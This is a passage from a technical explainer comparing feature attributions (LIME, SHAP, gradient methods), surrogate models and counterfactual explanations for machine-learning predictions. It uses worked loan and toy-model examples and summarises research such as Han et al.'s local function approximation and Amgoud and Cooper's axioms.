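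Lundberg and Lee describe every explanation of a prediction as a model itself, which they call the "explanation model". By that definition, a Shapley attribution is a surrogate, which is one reason people confuse the two families. But it is an unusual surrogate because it accepts only eight inputs, each a mixture of this applicant and the typical one. Nobody can run it on a new applicant, which is a large part of what surrogates are for. LIME's function has the same restriction when its inputs are on/off switches.

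The switches also make the coefficients an attribution. Because a switch only moves from 0 to 1, its coefficient equals the full change in g's output when the feature goes from its reference value to its actual one. If g took income in pounds instead, the coefficient would be a change per pound, and it would give a contribution only when multiplied by the difference between the actual and reference incomes.

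### Three numbers for one curve

These readings can differ widely even for a model with a single feature. Let f(x) = x³ and take the input x = 1. An analyst draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 1 with standard deviation s, and fits a straight line to f by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and x³ divided by s². Because the inputs are normally distributed, this equals the average of f's own slope, 3x², over the samples (Stein's lemma). The average of x² is 1 + s², so the fitted slope is 3 + 3s².

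With s = 0.1, the line's slope is 3.03, close to the curve's slope of 3 at x = 1. With s = 1, the line's slope is 6, and its value at x = 1 is 4, although f outputs 1 there. This is still the best line for the wider neighbourhood, so the analyst hasn't made a mistake.

An on/off comparison with a reference of 0 gives f(1) − f(0) = 1. LIME (without a penalty), KernelSHAP and occlusion all give this value, since only one line passes through two points. A paper could report 3.03, 6 or 1 as the local importance of x, and a reader who saw only the number couldn't tell whether it was a slope (3.03 or 6) or a contribution (1). Multiplying the slopes by the distance from the reference doesn't reconcile them with the contribution, because that distance is 1. The 3.03 would stay 3.03, about three times the total change in f.

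### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring results like these under one definition, which they call *local function approximation*. The analyst chooses a class G of simple models, a distribution of random perturbations ξ, an operation that combines ξ with x (such as adding or multiplying), and a loss ℓ. The explanation is the member of G with the lowest average loss:

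g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

The loss must be zero only when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. (If the loss compares slopes, f and g may still differ by a constant.) Eight popular methods fit this scheme, all with linear models as G. Four of them use gradients, so they aren't model-agnostic. The last column of the table gives each method's result for the cubic at x = 1.

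| Method | Perturbed input | What the loss compares | Result for x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | x plus normal noise, as its width shrinks to 0 | Slopes | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise of width s | Slopes | 3 + 3s² |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | x plus normal noise of width s | Outputs | 3 + 3s² |
| Gradient × Input | x times a random number, as its range shrinks towards 1 | Slopes | 3 |
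| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 1 |
| LIME | x with random features set to 0, exponential kernel | Outputs | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to 0, Shapley kernel | Outputs | 1 |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to 0 | Change in output | 1 |

The match holds mostly by definition for LIME and KernelSHAP, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because both methods already fit a linear model to f's outputs. It is more surprising for the gradient methods. SmoothGrad averages f's gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is the same as fitting the linear model whose slopes best match f's.

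Han and colleagues also prove what they call a *no free lunch theorem*. For any f, there is a smallest worst-case error that a member of G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large. The proof takes the input where the explanation has its largest error and draws a neighbourhood along the straight line from x to that input. For the cubic on inputs from −2 to 2, the best straight line is 3x, and its largest error is 2. So any line that fits well around 1 must be off by at least 2 somewhere in that range.

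Their experiments used data on life expectancy (2,938 records with 20 features) and home-equity credit (9,871 records with 24 features). For each data set, they trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test cases. In the first experiment, they computed seven of the methods twice, once with standard software and once from their own definition, and the two results for each method closely agreed. The methods also formed two groups, one containing SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients and the other containing the remaining five. In the second experiment, which used a linear model, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the model's weights, while the other five methods returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

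The third experiment tested how well each method identified important and unimportant features. When Han and colleagues set features to zero, the methods that switch features off or scale them towards zero did best. When they added normal noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. These results fit the theorem, but they also mean that which method does best depends largely on the choice of test.

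They propose a principle for choosing a method, *model recovery*, which requires that if f itself belongs to G, the method returns f for some setting of the noise. For continuous features, this principle favours methods that add noise, and for binary features it favours methods that use switches. None of the eight methods satisfies it for features with several discrete values, so the analyst would have to design a new one. Methods that scale the input can satisfy it after a small change to their loss, but methods that use switches can still fail on continuous data. For example, if f(x) = sin(x) and x = π, f outputs 0 whether the feature is on or off, so the feature looks irrelevant.

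### What the framework leaves out

Under the guiding principle, a method that doesn't recover the model fails, even if it correctly answers a different question. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income. For an applicant with an income of £30,000, SmoothGrad returns 0.01 per £1,000, and KernelSHAP with a reference of zero returns 0.30. Only SmoothGrad recovers the model, but 0.30 is exactly what the applicant's income contributed compared with having none. Model recovery is a sensible test for surrogates, but it penalises attributions for measuring contributions, which is their purpose.

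The principle is also little help with complex models. SmoothGrad passes at every noise width, so the principle can't be used to choose between 3.03 and 6 for the cubic. Han and colleagues say that, once the type of data has narrowed the list, the choice depends on finding the most suitable neighbourhood, but finding it was already the difficulty. The theorem doesn't identify that neighbourhood either, because its second neighbourhood can extend any distance from x. It rules out a single explanation that fits everywhere, but two sensible neighbourhoods close to x might still give nearly the same answer.

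LIME fits the definition only loosely, because Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same inputs. They write that approximating a model of continuous features with a function of zeros and ones "is not true function approximation". Their versions of LIME and KernelSHAP also set every absent feature to zero, so the scheme does not cover the disagreement between interventional and conditional averages.

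The framework doesn't cover some methods. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network's layers, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so they can't be approximations of that function. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, a popular method for images, and they cover only feature importance, which leaves out anchors and counterfactuals. They leave the question of which simple models people understand to future research. The framework is most convincing as an account of why methods disagree, because methods that fit different neighbourhoods with different losses can give different results even when each is accurate in its own neighbourhood.

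### Why LIME's answers change between runs

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) listed sampling as a source of uncertainty. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. At the default kernel width of 0.25, the lists had a Jaccard index (shared items divided by items in either list) of about 0.4, even with over 2,000 samples, so two lists typically shared about 11 of their 20 patches.

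Tan and colleagues trace the instability to LIME's sample weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had given as the reason it was "fairly robust to sampling noise". In an image with 20 patches, a random sample has about half of them switched off and gets a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one patch off gets a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and just two samples in 100,000 have one patch off or none. The weighted errors are then so small that the penalty on large coefficients in this version of LIME dominates the fit and shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. At this width, the surrogate reproduced almost none of the variation in the model's outputs.

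Their remedy is to build the weights into the sampling, so that the program mostly draws samples that matter. They report that this version, GLIME-Binomial, gives stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. At the default width, this stability may mean less than it seems. By their formula, the program would keep each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999, so 400 samples would almost certainly all be copies of the unaltered image. An explanation based on those would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the patches. The improvement at larger widths doesn't have this problem.

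Tan and colleagues also object that LIME's samples aren't really local. On their photographs, a typical sample was about 70% as far from the original as an all-zero image was. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normal noise to the image and needs no reference. This makes the surrogate more local, but it also changes what the coefficients measure. For the cubic, replacing switches with normal noise changes the answer from 1 to 3 + 3s², so an analyst who made this change for stability would get a slope instead of a contribution.

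### When is a local explanation informative?

A stable explanation that fits well near x might still reveal very little about the model. Günther and colleagues assume that, before seeing the explanation, a person knows the output f(x) and a class of functions that f belongs to. Many functions in that class have the same output at x, and fewer also have the same explanation. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if this smaller group is also less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

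By this standard, most local explanations of unrestricted models fail. If f could be any differentiable function, its gradient at x isn't informative, because the slope could change sharply very close to x. The gradient becomes informative if f's slopes are limited and change only gradually, or if the explanation includes a guarantee that the gradient is stable around x. Interventional Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. Shapley values of this kind can fail even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, although they recover each feature's contribution exactly. Anchors are informative for trees of unlimited depth only if their precision is 100%.

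These results are proofs that assume exact calculations, so better software won't change them. It is less clear how much they matter in practice. Shapley values still rule out every function that would have divided the applicant's score differently, and that may be all she wants to know. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods examine f at other inputs anyway, so it is fair to ask what they reveal about f there. Real models also lie between the extremes in the proofs, and Günther and colleagues leave open how smooth a model must be for its explanations to be useful.

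They treat LIME only as an approximate gradient, but their result on anchors suggests what a surrogate g would need in order to restrict f. If g came with a region and a guarantee that g stays within 0.02 of f everywhere in that region, it would restrict f throughout the region, as a perfect anchor does. An average fidelity score is more like an imperfect anchor, because f can be close to g on average and still take almost any value at particular points. LIME's list of coefficients comes with neither a region nor a guarantee.

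## What does a counterfactual explanation say?

A counterfactual explanation concerns only one altered input, so it doesn't need the region or guarantee that LIME's coefficients lack, and anyone who can query the model can check it. For this reason, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, call counterfactuals "always truthful" about the model and say that explanations relying on a simpler stand-in "lie" about it.

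A query can't fully confirm an explanation that follows the template Wachter and colleagues proposed. The template's first sentence gives the score and presents the values of certain variables as the reason for it. The second gives other values that would have produced a different score, with everything else held constant. Suppose an altered loan application has an income of £45,000 and seven years at the same address instead of six, and it scores 0.50. The second sentence is true, but if the extra year had no effect on the score, time at the address wasn't a reason for the refusal, and the first sentence is misleading. Searching for the closest altered input helps because it removes changes that don't affect the score.

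### The objective, term by term

To find the altered input x*, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ (f(x*) − y*)² + d(x, x*)

where y* is the desired output. The first term grows as the model's output moves away from y*, and the second grows as x* moves away from the original input. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

For the distance d, they suggest

d(x, x*) = Σ |xₖ − x*ₖ| / MADₖ

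where the sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the *median absolute deviation* of feature k, meaning the median distance of its values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot from person to person. Suppose the deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debts. Raising the applicant's income by £15,000 is then a distance of 1.5, and paying off £9,000 of her debts is a distance of 2.25, so the income change is closer. In plain pounds, paying off the debts would be closer.

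The effect of this choice can be dramatic. For one law student with a below-average predicted grade, Wachter and colleagues looked for the closest student with an average prediction, using three different distances:

| | Earlier grade average | Entrance test score |
|---|---|---|
| The real student | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
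| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first distance produced an absurd grade average, because a change of several points in the grade average is small next to test scores in the tens. The last distance did not change the grade average. When differences are squared, each further step in the same feature adds more to the distance than the one before, so the solution with the smallest distance spreads the change over several features. With absolute differences, the tenth step adds as much as the first, and the search can put the whole change into whichever feature moves the prediction most for the distance added.

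The smallest possible case shows what λ does. Let f(x) = x, with an original input of 0, a target of 1 and a MAD of 1. The quantity to minimise is

λ(x* − 1)² + |x*|

Between 0 and 1, the objective's slope is 2λ(x* − 1) + 1. For λ above 1/2, the solution is where this slope is zero, at x* = 1 − 1/(2λ). For smaller λ, the solution is 0, because any move toward 1 raises the distance term by more than it lowers the error term. With λ = 1, x* is 0.5, and with λ = 10 it is 0.95. Since x* is below 1 for every finite λ, the program raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is within a chosen tolerance of the target.

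The remaining gap matters if the decision has a threshold. If the analyst set the loan applicant's target at 0.50 with a tolerance of 0.01, the search could stop at an altered application that scores 0.49, which the bank would still refuse. Setting the target slightly above the threshold avoids this.

### Validity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity

Later methods add requirements to closeness. The best-known is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), by Mothilal and colleagues, which searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises

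average validity penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives it the desired decision. A squared penalty with a target of 1 would keep pushing the model's output higher after it had crossed a threshold of 0.5, which leads to needlessly large changes to the input. DiCE uses a penalty that falls to zero once the output reaches about 0.73, so it doesn't push the output any higher.

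*Diversity* is the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals. Two counterfactuals at distance D have a similarity of 1/(1 + D). For a set of two, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1, and about 0.94 at distance 3. Moving them further apart soon adds little diversity.

*Sparsity* means changing few features. Mothilal and colleagues left it out of the objective because a count of changed features is hard to optimise. Instead, after generating each counterfactual, DiCE resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays the same.

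*Plausibility* means roughly that the altered input could exist. DiCE's objective has no term for it, although users can restrict which features change and by how much. In one test, the model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one of DiCE's four counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Researchers also use the word loosely. According to *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021), they have taken plausibility to involve sparsity, closeness to real data, closeness to other counterfactuals, causality or actionability.

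These requirements conflict. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) combines all of them in one objective for neural networks, measuring plausibility by the distance to the nearest real cases. On a credit data set, its counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those from Wachter and colleagues' method, and much more diverse. But they changed more features (18% against 10%) and were on average five times as far from the original (0.15 against 0.03). Mothilal and colleagues also found that more diverse counterfactuals were less close to the original, and they leave the balance between diversity and closeness to be set for each application.

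Even with fixed requirements, many different counterfactuals can be correct for one decision. The inputs that a model approves usually form a large region, and the applicant can enter it at many points. These counterfactuals can all be true together, since each concerns the model's output for a different input. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes such explanations as valid but "at odds with one another", though they conflict only if someone presents one of them as the only reason for the decision.

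A feature's absence from a counterfactual therefore doesn't show that it was irrelevant to the prediction. Wachter and colleagues' results for law students changed the race of both Black students to white, which shows that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The results for the white students left race unchanged, but that may be only because another change was closer. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. An applicant could then check a fact she suspected had counted against her, even if no search would have picked it.

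### Four things that share the word or the mathematics

So far, "counterfactual" has meant a nearby input with a different output. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, uses the word for what would have happened in the world if something had been different. Suppose people's debts equal £15,000, minus a fifth of their income, plus a personal amount. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, so her personal amount is £3,000. In Pearl's sense, if she had earned £45,000, she would have owed £9,000, whereas the nearest-input counterfactual leaves her debts at £12,000.

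The two can be told apart because Pearl's calculation needs a model of how the features affect one another, while the nearest-input search needs only f and a distance. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023), which uses Pearl's method to assess DiCE, likewise stresses that counterfactual explanations come from the trained model. Pearl's calculation also starts from a change and works out the resulting decision, which may be the same as before, whereas the search starts from a different decision and looks for a change that would produce it.

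Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because good ones are hard to build and because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their files. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, correcting it wouldn't change her recorded debts, so the nearest-input version is right for that purpose, though wrong for predicting what a better job would do for her. DiCE suggested marriage as a route to a higher income, which Mothilal and colleagues attributed to correlations in the data. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless write that counterfactual explanations reveal "cause-effect relations in AI predictions" and place them high in Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. This is defensible if the effect is the model's output, but their method does not represent causes in the applicant's life.

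A *contrastive explanation* answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q is an alternative to what happened. For example, a nearest-input counterfactual can answer "Why was I refused rather than approved?" A feature attribution can also answer it, though Albini and colleagues point out that the attribution's reference point should depend on the contrast someone has in mind. "Contrastive" therefore describes the question and doesn't specify what kind of explanation answers it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, report a narrower use, in which a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that must change to alter the decision.

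An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a change too small for anyone to see in a photograph of an animal might make the model give it a completely different label. The search can be the same as for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues describe one well-known attack, which finds the smallest change that alters a label, as a counterfactual "by a different name". The difference is whether the correct label changed too. If the photograph still shows the same animal, the new label is a mistake and the photograph is adversarial.

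This test works well for photographs but badly for loans. If an extra £1 of income turns a refusal into an approval, nobody knows whether the altered applicant would repay, because she is hypothetical. Requiring the altered input to be plausible helps with photographs, where changing the pixels usually produces something unlike any real image, but an applicant with £1 more income is plausible. An altered application could therefore be a correct counterfactual explanation and also exploit a flaw in the model.

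### Amgoud and Cooper's axioms and five types

Even nearest-input counterfactuals are only one member of a larger family. Amgoud and Cooper consider models that sort inputs with a limited number of possible values into classes. Their example chooses an outing for a friend from the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | Beach | Beach | Beach |
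| **Mild** | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| **Freezing** | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

An explanation here is a set of feature values, such as "hot" or "mild and skiing". Amgoud and Cooper state nine axioms that a method for producing such explanations might satisfy:

- *Success*: every input gets at least one explanation.
- *Non-triviality*: no explanation is empty.
- *Equivalence*: inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
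- *Feasibility*: the explanation contains only values that the input has.
- *Coreness*: it contains only values shared by every input with that decision.
- *Sceptical validity*: changing all of the input's values that appear in the explanation, and no others, always changes the decision, whatever the new values are.
- *Novelty*: the explanation contains no value that the input already has.
- *Strong validity*: no input containing these values gets the original decision.
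- *Weak validity*: putting these values into the original input changes its decision.

No method can satisfy all nine, and Amgoud and Cooper list seven smaller combinations that are also impossible. One obvious conflict is between feasibility and weak validity. No explanation can satisfy both, because putting values into an input that already has them changes nothing. A method could satisfy both only by returning no explanations, which violates success.

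Success, novelty and strong validity also conflict, though less obviously. Suppose a bank approves applicants who tick exactly one of two boxes. Someone who ticked neither could get approved by ticking the first. But the bank refuses applicants who tick both, so ticking the first box doesn't guarantee approval for everyone, and neither does ticking the second. No explanation made only of new values can give that guarantee.

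The remaining combinations define five types of counterfactual. A *necessary* reason is a set of values whose removal changes the decision, and a *sufficient* reason is a set of values whose presence changes it. All the examples below except the first are about a mild day with a climber, for which the decision is the mountain.

| Type | Defining axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, non-triviality | "Hot", for the beach: no other weather ever leads there |
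| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, sceptical validity | "Mild": in any other weather, this climber wouldn't go to the mountain |
| Global sufficient | Strong validity | "Mild and skiing": this combination never leads to the mountain |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, strong validity | "Reading": a reader never goes to the mountain |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, weak validity | "Skiing": on this mild day, a skier would go to the cinema |

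The last example is only credulous, because skiers do go to the mountain when it is freezing. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the usual methods, which search for the closest input with a different decision, all produce credulous explanations, the weakest type. For example, the £45,000 income would get this applicant the loan given her present debts and address. Someone else with the same income might be refused, and so might she if her debts grew before she applied again.

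Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because they are short and cover many changes at once. They cite earlier research on people's preference for concise explanations, but do not test the five types themselves. Necessary reasons would be rare in a loan file. "An income of £30,000" is a sceptical necessary reason only if every other income would lead to approval, and an applicant with £29,999 would surely be refused too. Such reasons could be common only if incomes were grouped into a few broad bands.

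### Methods that combine the families

Several methods seem to turn one kind of explanation into another. One is CF-SHAP, in which Albini and colleagues use counterfactuals as the reference point for Shapley values. In their experiments, the reference was the 100 closest people in the training data who got the opposite decision. A rejected customer is therefore compared with similar customers whom the model approved, rather than with a typical customer.

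Suppose the reference for the loan applicant is her own application with an income of £45,000, which scores 0.50. The gap is now −0.08, and income gets all of it because nothing else differs. If the reference is instead her application with £9,000 less debt, and this also scores 0.50, debts get the full −0.08. If the two references have equal weight, income and debts get −0.04 each. The attribution therefore depends on how the counterfactuals were chosen. It also leaves out their values, since the −0.08 for income doesn't include the £45,000. CF-SHAP partly makes up for this by giving each feature an arrow, which points up if the reference cases have a higher average value for that feature and down if they have a lower one.

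Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on two lending datasets and one on wine quality, using simulated users who changed the highest-ranked features in the suggested direction. These users got a different decision more often, and with smaller changes, when they followed CF-SHAP than when they followed ordinary Shapley values. But CF-SHAP suggested directions for each case, while the other methods had to use one set of directions for everyone, so some of the advantage may come from the directions rather than the attributions.

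Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, apply the same idea to medical images. They use Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference image by the model's average slope along the path between the two images. With a black reference, a black pixel gets no attribution, even when the darkness is the sign of disease. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a generated healthy version of the patient's own image as the reference. Such an image is hard to generate well, but they prove that with a perfect one, only diseased areas get any attribution, because a pixel that is the same in both images has a difference of zero.

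Other methods start from a counterfactual and derive importance scores from it. Goldwasser and Hooker alter images through a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures from a short list of numbers. They adjust those numbers instead of the pixels, which makes invisible adversarial changes less likely. Separate models then estimate how much each visible attribute changed, such as whether a person is smiling or wearing glasses, and these estimates are the scores. But the scores measure how much the picture changed, not how much each change affected f. If the alteration adds both a smile and glasses, both can score highly even if f ignores glasses. The scores also needn't add up to the change in output, so they aren't attributions in the sense of dividing a prediction among features.

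GradCFA scores each feature by averaging the model's slope for that feature over every step of its search and dropping the sign. The search begins at random values, so the average covers points that may be far from the applicant, and the scores describe the path to the counterfactual more than the original prediction.

Attributions can also guide the search for counterfactuals. Sanderson and colleagues describe an earlier method, DECE, that finds sparse counterfactuals by changing only the most influential features, and *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses Shapley values for the same purpose. The attribution narrows the search, but finding values that change the decision still requires querying the model.

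Mothilal and colleagues built a surrogate model from an original input and up to ten of its counterfactuals. It predicts the decision for a new input by copying the decision for the nearest of these points. They meant it as a stand-in for a person guessing how the model works, and near the original input it was about as accurate as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. With only one counterfactual, the surrogate can be systematically wrong. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the nearest approved income is £45,000, the surrogate approves anyone above the midpoint of £37,500, but the bank's model still refuses the applicant at £44,000. DiCE's validity penalty pushes its counterfactuals past the threshold, which moves the midpoint closer to the real boundary and should make the error smaller.

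## Do the three kinds give the same answer about one decision?

The three kinds of explanation are easiest to compare on a model that anyone can work out by hand. Suppose a second bank uses the formula

score = 3 × history + 1 × savings + 2 × income

where history is in years, savings are in thousands of pounds and income is in tens of thousands. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with one year of credit history, no savings and an income of £20,000 has x = (1, 0, 2) and scores 7. The reference point is a customer with (1, 5, 1), who scores exactly 10.

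| | History | Savings | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference point | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Slope of a surrogate in these units | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution | 0 | −5 | +2 |
| Single change that brings the score to 10 | +1 | +3 | +1.5 |

A linear surrogate can match this model exactly, and its slopes rank history first. The attribution multiplies each slope by the difference between the applicant and the reference point. History gets zero because the applicant and the reference point both have one year of it, while the contribution from savings is larger than the whole shortfall of 3. Shapley values and occlusion give the same numbers here because the model has no interactions, so the differences in this example don't come from disagreement among attribution methods.

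If distance is the total change in these units, the closest counterfactual is one more year of history. She can't add a year at will, so the search might have to hold history fixed. The smallest change is then 1.5 more units of income, which means earning £35,000. The attribution for income was positive, but both results are correct. Her income helps her compared with the reference customer, who earns less, and an even higher income would get her the loan.

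Two of the answers also depend on the units. If the bank records savings in tens of thousands of pounds, the slope for savings becomes 10 and the required change becomes 0.3. Savings now come first in both the surrogate's ranking and the counterfactual search, although the model treats every applicant as before. The attribution for savings stays at −5, because the slope is ten times larger and the difference from the reference is ten times smaller. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which makes the search independent of the units.

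In a linear model, the change needed in one feature alone is the shortfall divided by that feature's slope. The steepest feature therefore needs the smallest change, so a surrogate and a counterfactual search rank the same feature first if they use the same scale and every feature is free to change. The attribution can differ from both because it also depends on the reference. With the reference (3, 1, 2), which scores 14, the attributions are (−6, −1, 0), and history comes first too.

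A surrogate's coefficients can also equal the attributions. If the analyst fits the surrogate to on/off switches, as in LIME, its constant is 10 and its coefficients are 0, −5 and +2. Without a complexity penalty, the sample weights make no difference, because a weighted sum fits all eight settings exactly.

An analyst who has the exact slopes and the constant can calculate the other two explanations, given a reference, a threshold and a distance. But even for a model this simple, neither of those two explanations is enough on its own to recover all three slopes. Dividing each attribution by the difference from the reference gives the slopes for savings and income, but 0/0 for history. The counterfactual (2, 0, 2) and the two scores give only the slope for history.

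### Two models with the same Shapley values

In the linear model, each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Suppose two banks ask only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has a guarantor. The first bank lends if she has both (AND), and the second lends if she has at least one (OR). The applicant has both, so x = (1, 1) and both models output 1. At the reference, (0, 0), both models output 0.

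In the AND model, a feature contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, and in the OR model the order is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2 in both models.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME coefficients | (3/4, 3/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Closest input with output 0 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

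If the applicant lost her job, the first bank would refuse her and the second would still lend. A counterfactual search would show this difference, but the Shapley values don't. KernelSHAP's surrogate doesn't show it either, because for both models it is half the sum of the two features. For an applicant with only a job, the surrogate gives 1/2, while the AND model gives 0 and the OR model gives 1.

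LIME does distinguish the models if it gives more weight to samples close to x. The coefficients in the table use the sample weights from the earlier LIME example. A narrower kernel would again move them towards the occlusion values, which are zero for the OR model. A reader might take those zeros to mean that neither the job nor the guarantor mattered, although either one was enough to get the loan.

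### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

The job and the guarantor are each *necessary* in the AND model and each *sufficient* in the OR model. Most models fall between these extremes, so researchers have proposed ways to measure degrees of both. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a philosophical account of what it means for one thing to cause a particular event. They treat the features as possible causes and the model's decision as the event. A feature is a *but-for cause* if changing it alone would change the decision. Their two measures are

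necessity = P(the decision changes, when only this feature changes)

sufficiency = P(the decision stays the same, when this feature stays and the others vary)

Both depend on which values the features can take. Suppose the second bank's customers have 0 to 10 years of history, 0 to 10 thousand pounds in savings and 1 to 10 units of income, with all whole numbers equally likely. The measures for the refusal of the applicant with (1, 0, 2) are then:

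| | History | Savings | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | −5 | +2 |
| Necessity for the refusal | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| Sufficiency for the refusal | 8% | 7% | 7% |

History has an attribution of zero and the highest necessity of the three features. Nine of its ten other possible values would get her the loan. No feature comes close to guaranteeing a refusal on its own, because large enough values of the other two make up for it.

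Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features while LIME and SHAP favour sufficient ones, so people need both. Their example is a model that outputs yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both inputs equal to 1. LIME and SHAP give x₁ a much higher score. But lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 also changes the decision, so both features are but-for causes.

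The word "necessity" has a different meaning in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021). For a condition c, such as having a steady job, and an outcome y, the definitions there are

probability of sufficiency = P(the outcome is y, given that c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that the outcome is y)

Watson and colleagues compare the two to precision and recall, the standard measures for a classifier. With all four possible applicants equally likely, the job's numbers for the approval of (1, 1) are:

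| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, by either definition | 1/2 | 1 |
| Necessity: does losing the job change the decision? | 1 | 0 |
| Necessity: what share of approved applicants have a job? | 1 | 2/3 |

In the OR model, the job's necessity for this applicant is 0 by one definition and 2/3 by the other. Anyone who reports a "necessity score" therefore has to say which definition they used.

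The two papers also describe counterfactuals in opposite terms. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues associate them with necessity, because the altered feature was necessary for the original decision. Watson and colleagues define a counterfactual as the smallest change that is sufficient for the other decision. For the same reason, Amgoud and Cooper call nearest-input counterfactuals "credulous sufficient". Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different decisions.

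Watson and colleagues also relate Shapley values to sufficiency. For a model with yes/no outputs, the value function v(S) is the probability that the output is "yes" when the features in S keep their values, so it measures the sufficiency of S. A Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the sets it is added to. In the AND model, the job raises sufficiency only when the guarantor is already present, and in the OR model only when the guarantor is absent. The average is the same in both models, so the Shapley value doesn't show whether the job mattered with the guarantor or without it.

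*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes a third definition, based on how far the output moves. A set S is sufficient if keeping only its features leaves the output within a small distance ε of f(x). It is necessary if removing its features brings the output within ε of the reference output. An analyst then looks for a small set that minimises

α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap)

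where α runs from 0 (only necessity counts) to 1 (only sufficiency counts). By this definition, the loan applicant's credit history isn't necessary, because replacing her one year with the reference customer's one year does nothing. Savings and income together are both necessary and sufficient, with gaps of zero. So history is the most necessary feature when "removing" a feature means trying other values, and not necessary when it means substituting the reference value.

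This definition also shows why the AND and OR models get the same Shapley values. For a single feature in the AND model, the sufficiency gap is 1 and the necessity gap is 0. In the OR model, these values are swapped. With α = 1/2, the combined gap is therefore 1/2 in both models. The 2024 paper proves a related result for a game with two players, a set S and all the remaining features, where the payoff is how close the output is to f(x) rather than the output itself. If α is 1/2, a low combined gap guarantees that S has a high Shapley value in that game. To tell the AND and OR models apart, an analyst has to look at the two gaps separately.

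### Are the top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on three common data sets, covering people's incomes (8 features), LendingClub loans (8 features) and loans from a German bank (20 features). They ran DiCE and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method on 200 test cases from each data set, asking for between one and eight counterfactuals. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the search change only that feature and recorded how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and recorded how much the success rate fell.

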